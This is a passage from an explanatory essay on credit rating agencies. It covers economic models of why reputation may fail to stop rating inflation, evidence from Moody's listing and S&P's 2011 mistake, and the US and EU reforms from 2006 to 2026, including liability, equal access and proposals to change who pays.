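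If the agency earns another 2 a year from ordinary corporate ratings, it would lose that income too if investors caught it lying. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, honesty is then again more profitable.

| | Honest | Inflating, investors catch half | Inflating, investors catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other income | 5 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Other income of 2 a year | 25 | 9.2 | 20.7 |

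When a bad deal arrives, an honest agency weighs the fee of 1 against the chance of getting caught multiplied by the value of its business from next year on. Without other income, that value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so inflating the rating is profitable if the chance of getting caught is below about 22 per cent. With the other income, it is profitable only if the chance is below about 4 per cent.

The defenders had compared one fee of $30,000 with the profits of a whole firm, and on those figures even a tiny chance of exposure is enough to keep an agency honest. But an agency that loosens its criteria does so for every deal of the same kind, so it stands to gain the income from a whole product line, which in structured finance was a large part of the business.

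### Income from complex products

After the crisis, the agencies said that deliberate laxity would have put their reputation at too much risk. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested that defence with a model of a single agency that rates one project after another. Investors don't know whether the agency always tells the truth or publishes whichever grade will earn it the most over time. Its reputation is the probability they assign to its always telling the truth. The better its reputation, the more it can charge for a high grade. A low grade earns it nothing, because the project does not go ahead.

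In this model, reputation restrains the agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Where complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that an opportunistic agency will be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

The most trusted agency has the most to lose from inaccurate ratings, but it can also charge the most for a AAA grade. When complex products dominate its income, the gain from those fees outweighs the risk to its reputation. Confidence in the agency can therefore rise and fall in cycles, as it builds trust by rating accurately and then loses that trust by giving inflated ratings for the fees.

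The defenders cited the agencies' long record on corporate bonds as some of their best evidence that reputation worked. On Mathis and colleagues' account, the same record made it worthwhile for issuers to pay for a AAA grade on a mortgage security.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of honesty when bad deals rarely fail. Suppose investors think an agency is equally likely to be honest or to inflate every grade, and that half of an inflating agency's AAA deals are bad. If half of the bad deals fail visibly, five AAA deals in a row without a visible failure should raise investors' confidence in the agency's honesty from 50 to 81 per cent. If one bad deal in ten fails visibly, the same record should raise it only to 56 per cent.

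The result about other income assumes that investors who discover inflated mortgage ratings will also stop trusting corporate ones. In the worked example, corporate ratings kept the agency honest because exposure would have destroyed that business too. If investors keep trusting the corporate ratings, the income from them does not discourage the agency from inflating mortgage ratings at all. By 2006 Moody's was also earning more from structured products than from corporate bonds, which cast further doubt on the argument.

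As evidence, Mathis and colleagues report that the proportion of subprime RMBS that the three main agencies rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. The rise fits their prediction, but it would also fit if the agencies had honestly become more optimistic about house prices.

### Trusting investors and good times

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) paid more attention to investors. Some investors in their model are sophisticated and understand why an agency might mislead them, while others are trusting and take every grade at face value. Trusting investors can have sensible reasons for doing so. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has little reason to check a grade, and regulation may reward the manager for buying highly rated securities.

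In the model, half of the investments are good and never default, while the rest are bad and sometimes default. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the investment, and proposes a grade. The issuer pays only if it wants the grade published, so the agency earns nothing from an unfavourable grade. If an investment with a good grade defaults, investors learn for certain whether the agency misreported its signal. If it did, they ignore the agency from then on.

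Bolton and colleagues call that last assumption somewhat extreme. It favours the defenders, because real investors could not establish so easily what an agency had believed. Even so, the agency inflates whenever

fee > chance that its signal is right × chance that a bad investment defaults × value of its reputation.

If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of bad investments default, the expected penalty for inflating a rating is 18 per cent of the value of the agency's reputation. Any larger fee will tempt the agency to inflate. The fee it can charge depends on the number of trusting investors. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an agency that calls everything good, and they buy nothing at the inflated price. The issuer can still sell to trusting investors, who buy more than they would if they knew the truth. Together, the two groups are worse off with an inflating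 agency than with no agency.

A more accurate rating method does not necessarily make an agency more honest. It raises the fee the agency can charge, because trusting investors will pay more for a highly rated security. But it also makes a bad signal more likely to be correct, so an agency that inflates the rating anyway is more likely to be caught.

In a boom, investors check less and defaults are rarer, so an agency can earn higher fees and expects a smaller penalty for inaccurate ratings. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2013) models how an agency responds as fees, default rates and competition with investment banks for skilled analysts change over time. In the model, the agency rates less accurately in booms than in recessions, though the difference is smaller if booms tend to last.

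In the worked example, doubling fees for one year doubles the immediate gain from inflating a rating but leaves the value of the agency's future business unchanged. Inflating ratings is then profitable when the chance of exposure is below 44 per cent, instead of 22. If fees double permanently, the value of future business doubles too, and the threshold stays at 22 per cent. An agency is therefore most tempted to inflate ratings when it suspects that the boom is about to end.

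The decline in the agencies' rating standards for mortgage securities before mid-2007 is consistent with these models, but it could also reflect honest over-optimism. Bolton and colleagues predict that agencies will inflate ratings more for issuers who bring them more business, and later studies of mortgage securities found this pattern.

### Why another agency may not help

A seller of bad goods usually loses customers to competitors, but the customers for ratings are issuers, who may prefer generous ones. Bolton and colleagues found that investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one, even when both agencies are truthful.

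If each agency judges an investment correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a bad investment has a 20 per cent chance of a good report from one agency but a 36 per cent chance of at least one good report from two. The issuer can publish the good report and not pay for the other. Trusting investors then believe the published grade as much as they would if there were only one agency.

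In their ranking of the possible markets, one truthful agency is better than two truthful ones, and two truthful ones are better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Two agencies that inflate are no better than one that does. Competition can still help if two agencies would be truthful where a monopoly would inflate. In the main model, this happens only if few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information, because otherwise the reward for inflating is too great.

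Bolton and colleagues then worked out the value of reputation within a two-period version of the model. There, the condition for inflating is the same with one agency or two, so the monopoly always does better. But every agency inflates in the second period because it has no future business to protect. Real agencies have no known final year, and Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet modelled several rating agencies competing indefinitely.

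Candelon, Gautier and Petit (2014), in *Market Power in the Credit Rating Industry*, instead blame too little competition. The audit firm Arthur Andersen had to leave the market when it lost its reputation after the collapse of its client Enron. Clients of PwC's subsidiary in Japan moved to its rivals after audit failures there. The rating agencies' forecasts also failed, but their sales of ratings to issuers did not fall. Moody's, S&P and Fitch held 94 per cent of the world market, and the European Commission put the cost of establishing a new agency at €300 million to €500 million over five years. In 2013 the consultancy Roland Berger tried to raise the money for one and failed.

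Andersen is not a pure case of lost reputation, because it also faced a criminal indictment. The larger problem is that Candelon and colleagues rely on issuers to leave inaccurate agencies. An issuer won't object to a grade that is too high if investors still accept it. The new competitor would need customers who wanted accuracy, and it would be more likely to find them where investors pay for ratings than where issuers do.

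Economic theory also gives little reason to expect new agencies to make ratings more accurate. In *Credit rating industry*, Jeon and Lovo (2013) survey the economic models, including one of their own in which a patient monopolist can establish a reputation by telling the truth, but a newcomer that must prove itself by a deadline cannot. The newcomer is too eager to look accurate to be credible, so its ratings reveal little of what it knows. But they also cite the case of S&P, which applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it began rating insurers, a business in which A. M. Best had faced no competition. Together with the conflicting studies of Fitch's growth, this case suggests that the number of agencies alone does not determine whether competition makes them stricter or more lenient.

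### Honest agencies and biased grades

Fear for its reputation can stop an agency only from doing what it knows is wrong. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) examines whether ratings could be too high even if no agency did anything wrong.

Every agency in their model estimates what an asset will pay. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but they are right on average. The issuer can see one or two estimates privately before deciding what to publish. Investors then bid for the asset in an auction.

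If the issuer publishes only the higher of two independent estimates, the published one will be too high on average. With normally distributed errors, the excess is about 0.56 of the typical error (its standard deviation). If agencies typically miss by a tenth of a step on the rating scale when they grade a simple bond, choosing the higher rating adds about 0.06 of a step, too little to notice. If they typically miss by two steps on a complex security, it adds more than a full step. The bias grows with the number of agencies, to about 0.85 of the typical error for the highest of three ratings and 1.16 for the highest of five.

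Publishing both agencies' estimates makes investors less uncertain, so they bid more. For a simple asset, the two estimates are nearly the same, and the issuer gains more from this added certainty than it would from hiding the lower one. Shopping for ratings is profitable only when the asset is complex enough for the agencies to disagree substantially. An issuer that plans to shop may prefer an even more complex asset, because it offers a wider range of opinions to choose from.

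Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and simpler accounts of issuer-pays do not explain why shopping took 30 years to become a serious problem. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that it became one because the assets changed and investors did not realise how this would affect ratings.

The last part is essential because investors who know that an issuer may have hidden a bad opinion can mark down any security that is missing an opinion. But an investor who judged by the record of ordinary bonds would have had no reason to suspect a bias. Brian Clarkson of Moody's said in 2008 that the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals", according to a newspaper report that Bolton and colleagues quote.

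The model suits some mortgage securities better than it suits CDOs. Griffin and colleagues measured how often Moody's and S&P agreed on AAA, and two unbiased estimates would have agreed far less often. Skreta and Veldkamp do not deny that agencies may inflate ratings, but they argue that removing the agencies' conflict of interest would leave some bias as long as issuers could choose which ratings to publish.

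### A reputation with issuers

An agency also has a reputation with the issuers who pay it. Frenkel (2015) examines this "double reputation" in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*.

An arranger usually knows more about its loans than investors do. When it brings a poor pool to an agency and receives AAA, it learns that the agency is lenient. Investors see the same AAA but don't know how poor the pool was, so they can't detect the leniency until the losses arrive. The grade can therefore improve the agency's standing with the arranger before it harms its standing with investors. Jeon and Lovo explain that an agency in this position may earn less if its reputation for truthfulness becomes too strong, because issuers with something to hide will avoid it.

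A reputation for leniency is worth more to an agency when the same customers return often, as they did in structured finance. In the SEC's sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 per cent of the business, and in its sample of CDOs built from subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 per cent by number. Such an arranger could learn within a few months which agency was more lenient. The bankers' complaints to Clarkson about strict analysts show that arrangers did keep track.

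An agency can also use strictness to make money. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) study unsolicited ratings, which an agency publishes without the issuer's request. In their model, the agency gives a harsh unsolicited grade to punish an issuer that refuses to pay, which persuades others to accept higher fees. The harsh grade also convinces investors that the agency can resist the temptation to inflate grades. As Jeon and Lovo describe the model, the agency then uses this reputation to sell high grades to any issuer willing to pay. Unsolicited grades were extremely rare, according to Bolton and colleagues, so they cannot have played much part in the mortgage crisis. But the model gives a reason not to take a few well-publicised refusals as proof that a paid certifier is strict with everyone.

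### Rules that keep a discredited agency in business

The worked example assumed that an exposed agency loses everything. Partnoy argued in 1999 that an exposed agency would not lose everything, because banks and funds needed official grades whether or not they believed them.

Suppose such rules guarantee an exposed agency 0.4 a year. If investors catch half of the bad deals, inflating ratings is now worth about 5.8 instead of 3.1, and honesty is still worth 5. An agency that would have been honest now earns more by inflating, although it is just as likely to get caught as before.

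Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) built a model in which grades both inform investors and determine how regulators treat a security. Jeon and Lovo group it with models in which some investors will pay extra for a highly rated bond regardless of how accurate the rating is. They consider regulation the most sensible reason for investors to do this. An issuer will then pay for a high grade even if it contains no information. The agency has less reason to spend money on research or publish bad news, so ratings become higher and less accurate.

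In 2003 the SEC gave official recognition to DBRS, a Canadian agency that had already been rating bonds, which made it possible to test whether official status has a value of its own. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), as Jeon and Lovo report, found that interest rates on bonds DBRS rated then changed in line with its grades. The effect was strongest near the border between investment grade and junk, where the most rules apply. DBRS had not suddenly become better at analysis, so the change is good evidence, unavailable when Partnoy wrote, that investors were paying for the regulatory status of its grades.

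Cole and Cooley (2014) defend the issuer-pays model in *Rating Agencies*. They argue that reputation makes agencies accurate in the long run and that the conflict of interest created by issuers paying is largely a distraction. Some distortion will always remain, because buyers can choose not to reveal their ratings. But they think regulators' reliance on ratings distorted them more, especially as rules came to base banks' capital requirements on the measured risk of their assets.

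They are right that a bank that wants to hold less capital would still want high grades if someone else paid for the ratings, and as an investor it might itself prefer a lenient agency. But if regulators' reliance on ratings were the only cause, grades would rise for everyone who benefits from the rules. That would not explain why agencies favoured their best customers, as Efing and Hau found, or why S&P's corporate grades rose to match Moody's once issuers paid both. Regulation seems to have increased the demand for high grades and reduced the penalty for false ones, while fees influenced which customers received high grades.

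### Too much concern for reputation

In most of these models, concern for reputation pushes agencies toward accuracy, but other motives outweigh it. In *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, Mariano (2012) models an agency that has no conflict of interest and wants only to look competent, and finds that it still gives misleading grades.

The agency has private information about a project and knows whether that information is reliable. If it conflicts with the public evidence, an agency with unreliable information may follow the public evidence, because it does not want to be the only one to disagree and then turn out to be wrong.

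Suppose everyone believes that 90 per cent of some new type of security is sound. An agency, whose analysis is right 70 per cent of the time, finds that a particular one is unsound. The chance that it is sound is still about 79 per cent, so the agency is more likely to look right if it gives a good grade. But a simple good grade conceals what its analysts have learned, which is that the risk is about twice what the public thinks.

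When public opinion is only mildly favourable, the same agency may become too cautious. A bad grade raises the project's borrowing costs and may cause it to fail, after which nobody can tell that the grade was wrong. Competition changes which mistakes an agency makes. If it fears losing its place to a rival, it may contradict public opinion to suggest that it has special knowledge, or give a good grade so that the client will not ask a rival for a second opinion.

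Many investors regarded mortgage securities as conservative before 2007, and Mariano thinks a high grade was then the easiest way for an agency to look competent. She also quotes a case from the SEC's 2008 examination. The members of one agency's foreign surveillance committee knew that a model with an error had produced the ratings of almost a dozen securities. They left the ratings alone for several months, until the agency downgraded the securities for other reasons. According to the agency, the committee had considered its reputational interest in keeping the error private.

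This mechanism does not involve fees, so it cannot explain why large clients received better grades. But it means that a certifier with no financial stake in the answer may still hide its findings. The risk is greatest when its methods are uncertain and most people have already made up their minds.

### What happened when the incentives changed

Models can show that inflating ratings would be profitable, but not that any agency inflated them for that reason. Better evidence comes from cases where one agency's incentives changed and a competitor's did not.

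Moody's became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2000. By the end of 2005 its market value was about $18 billion, more than four times its initial value, according to Jeon and Lovo. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) compared Moody's grades with S&P's before and after the listing. S&P was a useful comparison because its owner, McGraw-Hill, was already listed. The paper found that Moody's grades became more favourable to issuers relative to S&P's after the listing, for both corporate bonds and structured products, and particularly for likely large clients.

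A manager under pressure to raise this year's profit gives less weight to future profit. In the worked example, suppose next year's profit counts for 0.7 as much as this year's, instead of 0.9. Inflating grades is then worth about 2.1 and grading honestly only 1.7, even if investors catch half of the bad deals. Moody's stock market listing may have had this effect, but Clarkson was rising through the firm at about the same time, and comparing grades cannot separate his influence from the shareholders'.

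In 2011 a procedural mistake cost S&P a large part of its business in rating securities backed by commercial property loans. Several agencies usually rate the same security, so Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, could compare S&P's ratings with those of other agencies. They found that after the mistake S&P eased its standards relative to the other agencies and won back some of the business.

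If the defenders' argument were right, S&P would have become stricter to regain investors' confidence. Instead, it seems to have regained business while its grades were becoming more generous. This is one agency in one market, and S&P may have sincerely decided that its earlier standards were too harsh. Still, an agency may need to do different things to win back arrangers than to win back investors.

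Investors lost some confidence in agencies that made mistakes. The thesis *Essays on the impact of financial crises on the reputation and behavior* (2014) reports that investors reacted little or not at all to an agency's rating changes after seeing it make an error. Candelon and colleagues, however, saw no matching fall in sales. These findings suggest that reputation failed because investors' distrust did not drive the agency's customers away. Issuers still needed a grade to satisfy regulators and funds' investment rules, and every established agency had made similar mistakes.

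The crisis may nevertheless have made the agencies more careful. Becker, who worked on both the commercial-mortgage study and the earlier study of Fitch's growth, thinks ratings are slightly better than they were before the crisis. He credits the damage to the agencies' reputations and the American settlements. Since both happened in the same period, the improvement does not show that reputation would have been enough without the lawsuits. He also thinks the few established agencies have a reason to be accurate because their large profits give them more to lose.

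### When reputation restrains a paid certifier

The expected penalty for a false certificate is the chance that someone detects it, multiplied by the chance that customers act on the discovery and by what the certifier would then lose. If any of these is close to zero, the others provide little protection. Jeon and Lovo conclude from the models that truthful ratings depend on the difference in fees, the certifier's accuracy, how urgently it needs to build a name, and its standing with issuers. Together with the other models and the tests, this suggests that reputation is most likely to work under the following conditions.

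- Mistakes come to light soon, and outsiders can distinguish a false certificate from bad luck. A product that fails only in a rare disaster makes this difficult.
- Enough of the people who rely on the certificate check its quality and are free to ignore it. Rules that require the certificate weaken this condition even if everyone knows that it is unreliable.
- Losing that trust costs the certifier paying customers, and the damage spreads to the rest of its business.
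- No single product or customer brings in so much money that a few good years would make up for a ruined name.
- The certifier earns about the same whether its verdict is favourable or not.
- Customers cannot collect several opinions and hide the ones they dislike.
- Customers have little to gain from finding a lenient certifier, or little opportunity to learn which one is lenient. Otherwise a name for strict honesty may drive them away.
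- The certifier's methods are accurate enough that it can expect an unpopular finding to prove right.
- The certifier can afford to wait for its reputation to pay. A newcomer with little time to prove itself may not be able to, and neither may a manager who has to meet this year's profit target.

Some of these conditions are hard to satisfy together. A certifier with large, secure profits has more to lose and can be patient, as Becker suggests. But those profits may be secure because the people who distrust the certifier have no alternative.

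## What the reforms changed (2006–2026)

Congress tried to create alternatives to the established rating agencies even before the mortgage market collapsed. None of those agencies had downgraded the energy company Enron until four days before it went bankrupt in 2001. After critical hearings, Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in 2006. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) sorts reformers into those who blamed the conflict of interest created by issuers paying for their own ratings and wanted to restrain it, and those who blamed regulators' reliance on ratings and wanted to end it. The Dodd-Frank Act, a much larger law passed in July 2010, attempted both.

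### More agencies to choose from

The 2006 Act opened the closed list of NRSROs by requiring the SEC to register any applicant that could show it was competent. By 2011 the list had grown to ten.

The Act also forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and Dodd-Frank kept that ban. The SEC can police conflicts of interest, require disclosure and check whether an agency follows its own method. So it could object if an agency ignored its own model of house prices, but not if the model assumed that prices would always rise.

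A new agency struggles to win clients because it has no record of reliable ratings, which it can't build without clients. Most newcomers settled in niches, such as rating insurers or companies in their home countries. Egan-Jones (2026), a small rival, cites SEC figures showing that S&P accounted for 50 per cent of some 2.1 million ratings and Moody's for 31.7 per cent. That count weights small and large bonds equally, but the two firms' lead is very large on any measure.

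Competition increased more in structured finance. In 2015 SEC staff noted that some smaller agencies were still gaining market share, particularly in asset-backed securities (24/7 Wall St., *SEC Issues Annual Report on Credit Rating Agencies*, 2015). But some newcomers seem to have won business with generous ratings. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) cites a study of commercial mortgage-backed securities by Flynn and Ghent, which found that new entrants catered to issuers by giving higher ratings between 2009 and 2014.

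### Ratings in the rule books

Dodd-Frank ordered every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its regulations with its own standard of creditworthiness. This was close to what Partnoy had asked for in 1999. Regulators had adopted ratings because they could not easily define excessive risk themselves, and the new law did not make that easier. Egan-Jones notes that as late as June 2023, an SEC commissioner issued a statement on ending the reliance on ratings.

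The order also had limited reach. American states regulate insurance, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, still recognises certain agencies as rating providers. Egan-Jones (2026) advertises that it is one of them. According to Griffin and Nickerson, even the Federal Reserve divided debt markets by credit rating in its 2020 response to the pandemic.

Coffee expected the deletions to have little effect because investors also want ratings for their own legal protection. If a money market fund loses heavily on a bond, its directors can defend themselves by pointing to the bond's investment-grade rating. Fund directors fought hard to keep that defence. Coffee wanted to weaken it by requiring them to consider all the ratings on a security instead of relying on the most favourable one.

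He also doubted that regulation explained the agencies' power. The same three firms dominated Europe, where the rules relied less on their ratings, and Moody's and S&P had led the field before the SEC recognised any rating agency. This is a good argument about how they became dominant, but it does not address Partnoy's point that the rules protect agencies whose ratings are bad.

### Liability and the agencies' refusal in July 2010

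A company that sells securities to the public must file a registration statement. Any expert whose opinion it cites there is liable for misstatements unless the expert proves it was not negligent. An SEC rule had long exempted rating agencies. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption, which should have made the agencies liable for careless ratings, as accountants are for careless audits.

But an expert is liable only if it consents to being named, and the agencies refused consent. Another SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose the rating in the same document. Without the agencies' consent they could not comply, and public offerings briefly froze. On 22 July 2010 the SEC's staff suspended the disclosure rule for six months. Coffee expected a lasting compromise that would let issuers disclose ratings without making the agencies liable, which he thought would arguably frustrate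 Congress's intent.

He was unsure whether the agencies would have kept refusing if it had lost them business. The SEC gave way before they had to find out. A company can replace an accountant who refuses to be named, but every established rating agency faced the same new liability and so had the same reason to refuse.

Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue agencies for fraud. The House of Representatives had voted to make them liable for gross negligence, but Congress settled on a milder provision, which Coffee had drafted. An investor must still prove fraud to win. But the investor can now keep the case from being dismissed at the outset by stating specific facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the information behind its rating, or to have an independent firm verify it.

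Coffee's objection to a negligence standard is sound, though he is not a neutral judge of his own provision. An auditor's mistake usually affects one company, while a mistake in a rating model can affect hundreds of securities at once. A single judgment could bankrupt an agency, and no agency could repay more than a small fraction of investors' losses. Coffee wanted enough liability to make agencies check their facts, with a cap to keep them in business.

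It also remained unclear whether the First Amendment protected ratings of structured securities. A federal court in New York ruled in 2009 that it did not protect them when the securities were sold only to a limited group of institutions. The large settlements with S&P and Moody's don't show whether the new provision works, because they concerned ratings issued before the Act.

Until the crisis, the EU relied on a voluntary code, and an agency that departed from it only had to explain why. The EU made registration compulsory in 2009. In 2010 the European Commission proposed a single supervisor, now the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), with powers to investigate agencies, fine them and withdraw their licences. Under that plan, the supervisor could also examine an agency's methods, which the SEC may not regulate. In 2013 the EU added civil liability for serious breaches of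 its rules. It also added a rotation rule for securities built from other structured securities, as mortgage CDOs were. Under this rule, an agency may rate new deals backed by the same originator's assets for only four years.

Under mandatory rotation, an agency that must soon give up a client has less to gain from pleasing it, and the next agency may notice old mistakes. But the issuer chooses the next agency, so a reputation for leniency can still bring in work.

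### Separating, checking and sharing

The SEC wrote Rule 17g-5 under the 2006 Act to prohibit several kinds of conflict of interest. An analyst who helps decide a rating may not negotiate the fee for it, and an agency may not rate a security it helped design. These prohibitions remove some of the pressure on individual analysts, but they cannot remove the firm's interest in keeping the customer. A manager can still tell an analyst how much market share the firm has lost.

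To limit dependence on large clients, the rule also bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous year. This limit would barely have affected the big arrangers. Lehman Brothers, the largest arranger of mortgage securities in 2007, had 10.8 per cent of that market by Coffee's figures. Structured products made up 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006, so a client with that share of them would have supplied less than 5 per cent of the total. A small agency with few clients reaches the limit much sooner.

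In 2009 the SEC added an "equal access" requirement to the same rule to counter rating shopping. When an arranger hires an agency to rate a structured security, other registered agencies must be able to get the same data so that they can publish their own ratings. An arranger can still reject a strict agency, but it can no longer withhold the data that agency needs to rate the deal.

The rule's weakness is that nobody pays the second agency. It would have to spend money analysing the deal and give away the result, and a harsh grade might offend an arranger that could hire it next time. An agency that sells ratings to subscribers has a better reason to use the data. Coffee welcomed the rule mainly because such agencies had complained that issuers would not give them the facts.

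Congress also wanted someone to check the loans. Arrangers used to pay specialist firms to do this, the best known being Clayton Holdings. In the early 2000s an investment bank might have asked Clayton to review 25 to 40 per cent of the subprime loans in a pool, but by 2006 the usual figure was about 10 per cent. Buyers who planned to keep the loans had between half and all of them reviewed. Dodd-Frank requires a rating agency to disclose with each rating whether an outside firm did such checks and what it found, but the agency can still publish a rating without them.

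### Letting someone else choose the agency

None of these measures stopped issuers from choosing who rated them. In 2010 the Senate voted by a large majority for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have restricted that choice for structured securities. A board under the SEC would have picked the first agency to rate each deal. The issuer would still have paid, up to a reasonable limit set by the SEC, and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

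This would have stopped arrangers from threatening to take a deal elsewhere. In the final version of Dodd-Frank, Congress told the SEC to study the idea before deciding. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* list shows that the agency asked for comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012. The SEC has not adopted the scheme.

The proposal faces serious objections. If the board assigned deals by lottery or rotation, an agency would receive its share however well it performed, so it would have little reason to spend money on research. Coffee compares the likely result to tenured academics enjoying a quiet life. A board might also hand out deals as political favours. And if the three large agencies declined to take part and sold only second opinions, investors might ignore the board-assigned ratings.

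The board could instead reward accuracy, but accuracy is very hard to measure for the highest ratings. Before the crisis, S&P's AAA standard implied a default rate of 0.14 per cent over seven years. Suppose one agency meets that standard and another is so lenient that its AAA securities default twice as often. If each rates 500 securities AAA and defaults are independent, the accurate agency has a 50 per cent chance of at least one default within seven years, and the lenient one has a 25 per cent chance of none. A board that looked only at defaults would often reward the wrong firm. Lower ratings would provide evidence sooner, but arrangers made most of their money from AAA securities.

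Coffee himself wanted the board to poll large investors and appoint the agency most of them preferred. Agencies would then compete for the approval of people who stood to lose money. Some investors might vote for a lenient agency, but he thought they would be a minority.

### Who else could pay

Reformers have proposed several ways to change who pays for a rating, who picks the agency, or both.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the agency | Who sees the grade |
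|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | The issuer | The issuer | Everyone, if the issuer publishes it |
| Investor-pays | Subscribers | Each subscriber | Subscribers, and anyone they tell |
| Platform-pays | The issuer, through an exchange or a public board | The exchange or board | Everyone |
| Public agency | Taxpayers | Nobody has to | Everyone |

The Franken amendment was a form of platform-pays. Part of the case for investor-pays is that it makes the agency work harder. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models a firm that needs money for a project whose quality nobody knows. An agency can find out more by working harder, but no one can see how hard it works, so its fee has to depend on the grade it gives and on how the project turns out. In the model, the agency works less and makes larger errors when the firm orders the rating than when investors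 do.

But investors in the model order ratings too often. Suppose a $100 million project has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, in which case investors would lose half their money. A perfect check would prevent an expected loss of $500,000, so it is not worth buying for $1 million. If the chance is 10 per cent, the same check prevents an expected loss of $5 million and is worth buying. When investors pay, ratings are better, but money is wasted on rating projects that hardly need it. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh therefore conclude that either arrangement can be better overall, depending on what people already believe about the project.

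Their model excludes rating shopping and assumes that the firm knows no more about its project than investors do. Both assumptions favour issuer-pays, because rating shopping and issuers' private information caused much of the trouble with mortgage securities.

They also explain why an agency might be slow to correct itself even if its fee depended on results. The strongest way to encourage a careful first rating is to pay only if the agency keeps the same grade and the project's outcome matches it. But an agency that later discovers a mistake then earns nothing by admitting it. Paying for corrections weakens the reason to be careful at the start, so even the best compromise pays too little for them, and they come late. Coffee adds that an agency could not wait until a bond matured to collect its fee, and that refunding the issuer for a bad rating would reward the party that had asked for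 that rating.

The main obstacle to having investors pay for ratings is free riding. Suppose a rating costs $300,000 to produce and would be worth $20,000 to each of 30 funds, or $600,000 in total. If ten funds subscribe and the rest learn the grade from others, the agency collects $200,000 and loses money on a rating that was worth producing. A law could require every large investor to buy its own rating, but funds compete on cost and would oppose it. The SEC also has authority over only particular kinds of investors, such as mutual funds.

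Investors have conflicts of interest too. A fund manager who may buy only investment-grade bonds but wants a higher return will prefer an agency that rates risky bonds BBB. Once the fund owns a bond, a downgrade may force it to sell at a loss, so it also prefers ratings that don't change. Coffee thinks inflated and slow-moving ratings suited many buyers as well as sellers before the crisis. If investors ordered ratings separately, this could get worse, because each could look for an agency that shared its appetite for risk.

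Even so, agencies that investors pay seem to have done better in practice. Cornaggia and Cornaggia, cited by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by subscriptions. Moody's was slower to reflect bad news, and its grades were more generous mainly near the bottom of investment grade, where rules make a higher grade most valuable. Xia also found that competition from Egan-Jones, another small agency paid by investors, improved S&P's grades. But both small agencies had few customers whose regulatory position depended on their grades, and they might come under more pressure if they had more such customers.

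Egan-Jones also shows how hard it is for such an agency to grow. The SEC once barred it from rating asset-backed and government securities for 18 months, making it the first rating agency barred by the SEC, according to a Risk.net headline. In October 2025 it applied to return to both markets. The SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings with integrity (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). On 12 August 2026 the SEC rejected the application because it contained inaccurate information about the firm's ratings of asset-backed securities (Corso, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, 2026).

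In March the SEC (2026) had also refused Egan-Jones an exemption from the 10 per cent rule. Late in 2025 a client had asked for an unexpectedly large number of ratings, which would have taken the firm over the limit. The firm argued that the limit burdens small competitors and that there are fewer conflicts when investors pay. Most of its business comes from investors, according to Egan-Jones (2026). The rule is indeed harder on small firms, but an investor that supplies a tenth of an agency's income can also threaten to leave, and it may have its own reasons to want a high grade.

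A public agency would avoid free riding, since taxpayers would fund it and everyone could read its ratings. Coffee worries about political pressure, and asks whether a federal agency would have dared to call General Motors' bonds junk, or a German one to downgrade Volkswagen. The European Commission considered a regional agency in 2010, just after private agencies had angered European governments by downgrading Greece. A public agency might still be useful as a second opinion alongside private ones, which is how Coffee would have used it.

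Issuer-pays survived largely because the people who would have had to replace it had little to gain. Investors get ratings without a separate bill, and a high rating protects the managers who rely on it. Issuers keep the right to choose. Regulators would have had to force one of these groups to give something up for a public that seldom thinks about bond ratings, and they had seen in July 2010 how quickly a dispute with the agencies could halt the market. The worst failures were confined to structured products, so there was little pressure to change how companies and cities obtained their ratings. Auditors and other financial gatekeepers also take fees from the companies they check, so the arrangement looked less peculiar to people in finance than it does to outsiders.

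### Ratings after the crisis

Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to examine every registered agency each year, and the examiners have often found agencies breaking their own rules. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods in deciding ratings, and that every large agency had failed to keep adequate records. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that examiners saw better procedures but still found agencies departing from their published criteria. The examiners' reports do not name the firms, so investors can't use them to avoid the careless ones.

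The pandemic was a more revealing test. Griffin and Nickerson studied 1,185 collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) issued between 2014 and 2019 and worth $591 billion. A CLO is a CDO backed by corporate loans, a type that had come through the 2008 crisis fairly well. Most of the loans were rated around B. By the end of August 2020, S&P had downgraded 30 per cent of the loans by value and Moody's 26 per cent of those it rated. Yet each had downgraded only about 2 per cent of the CLO tranches backed by those loans.

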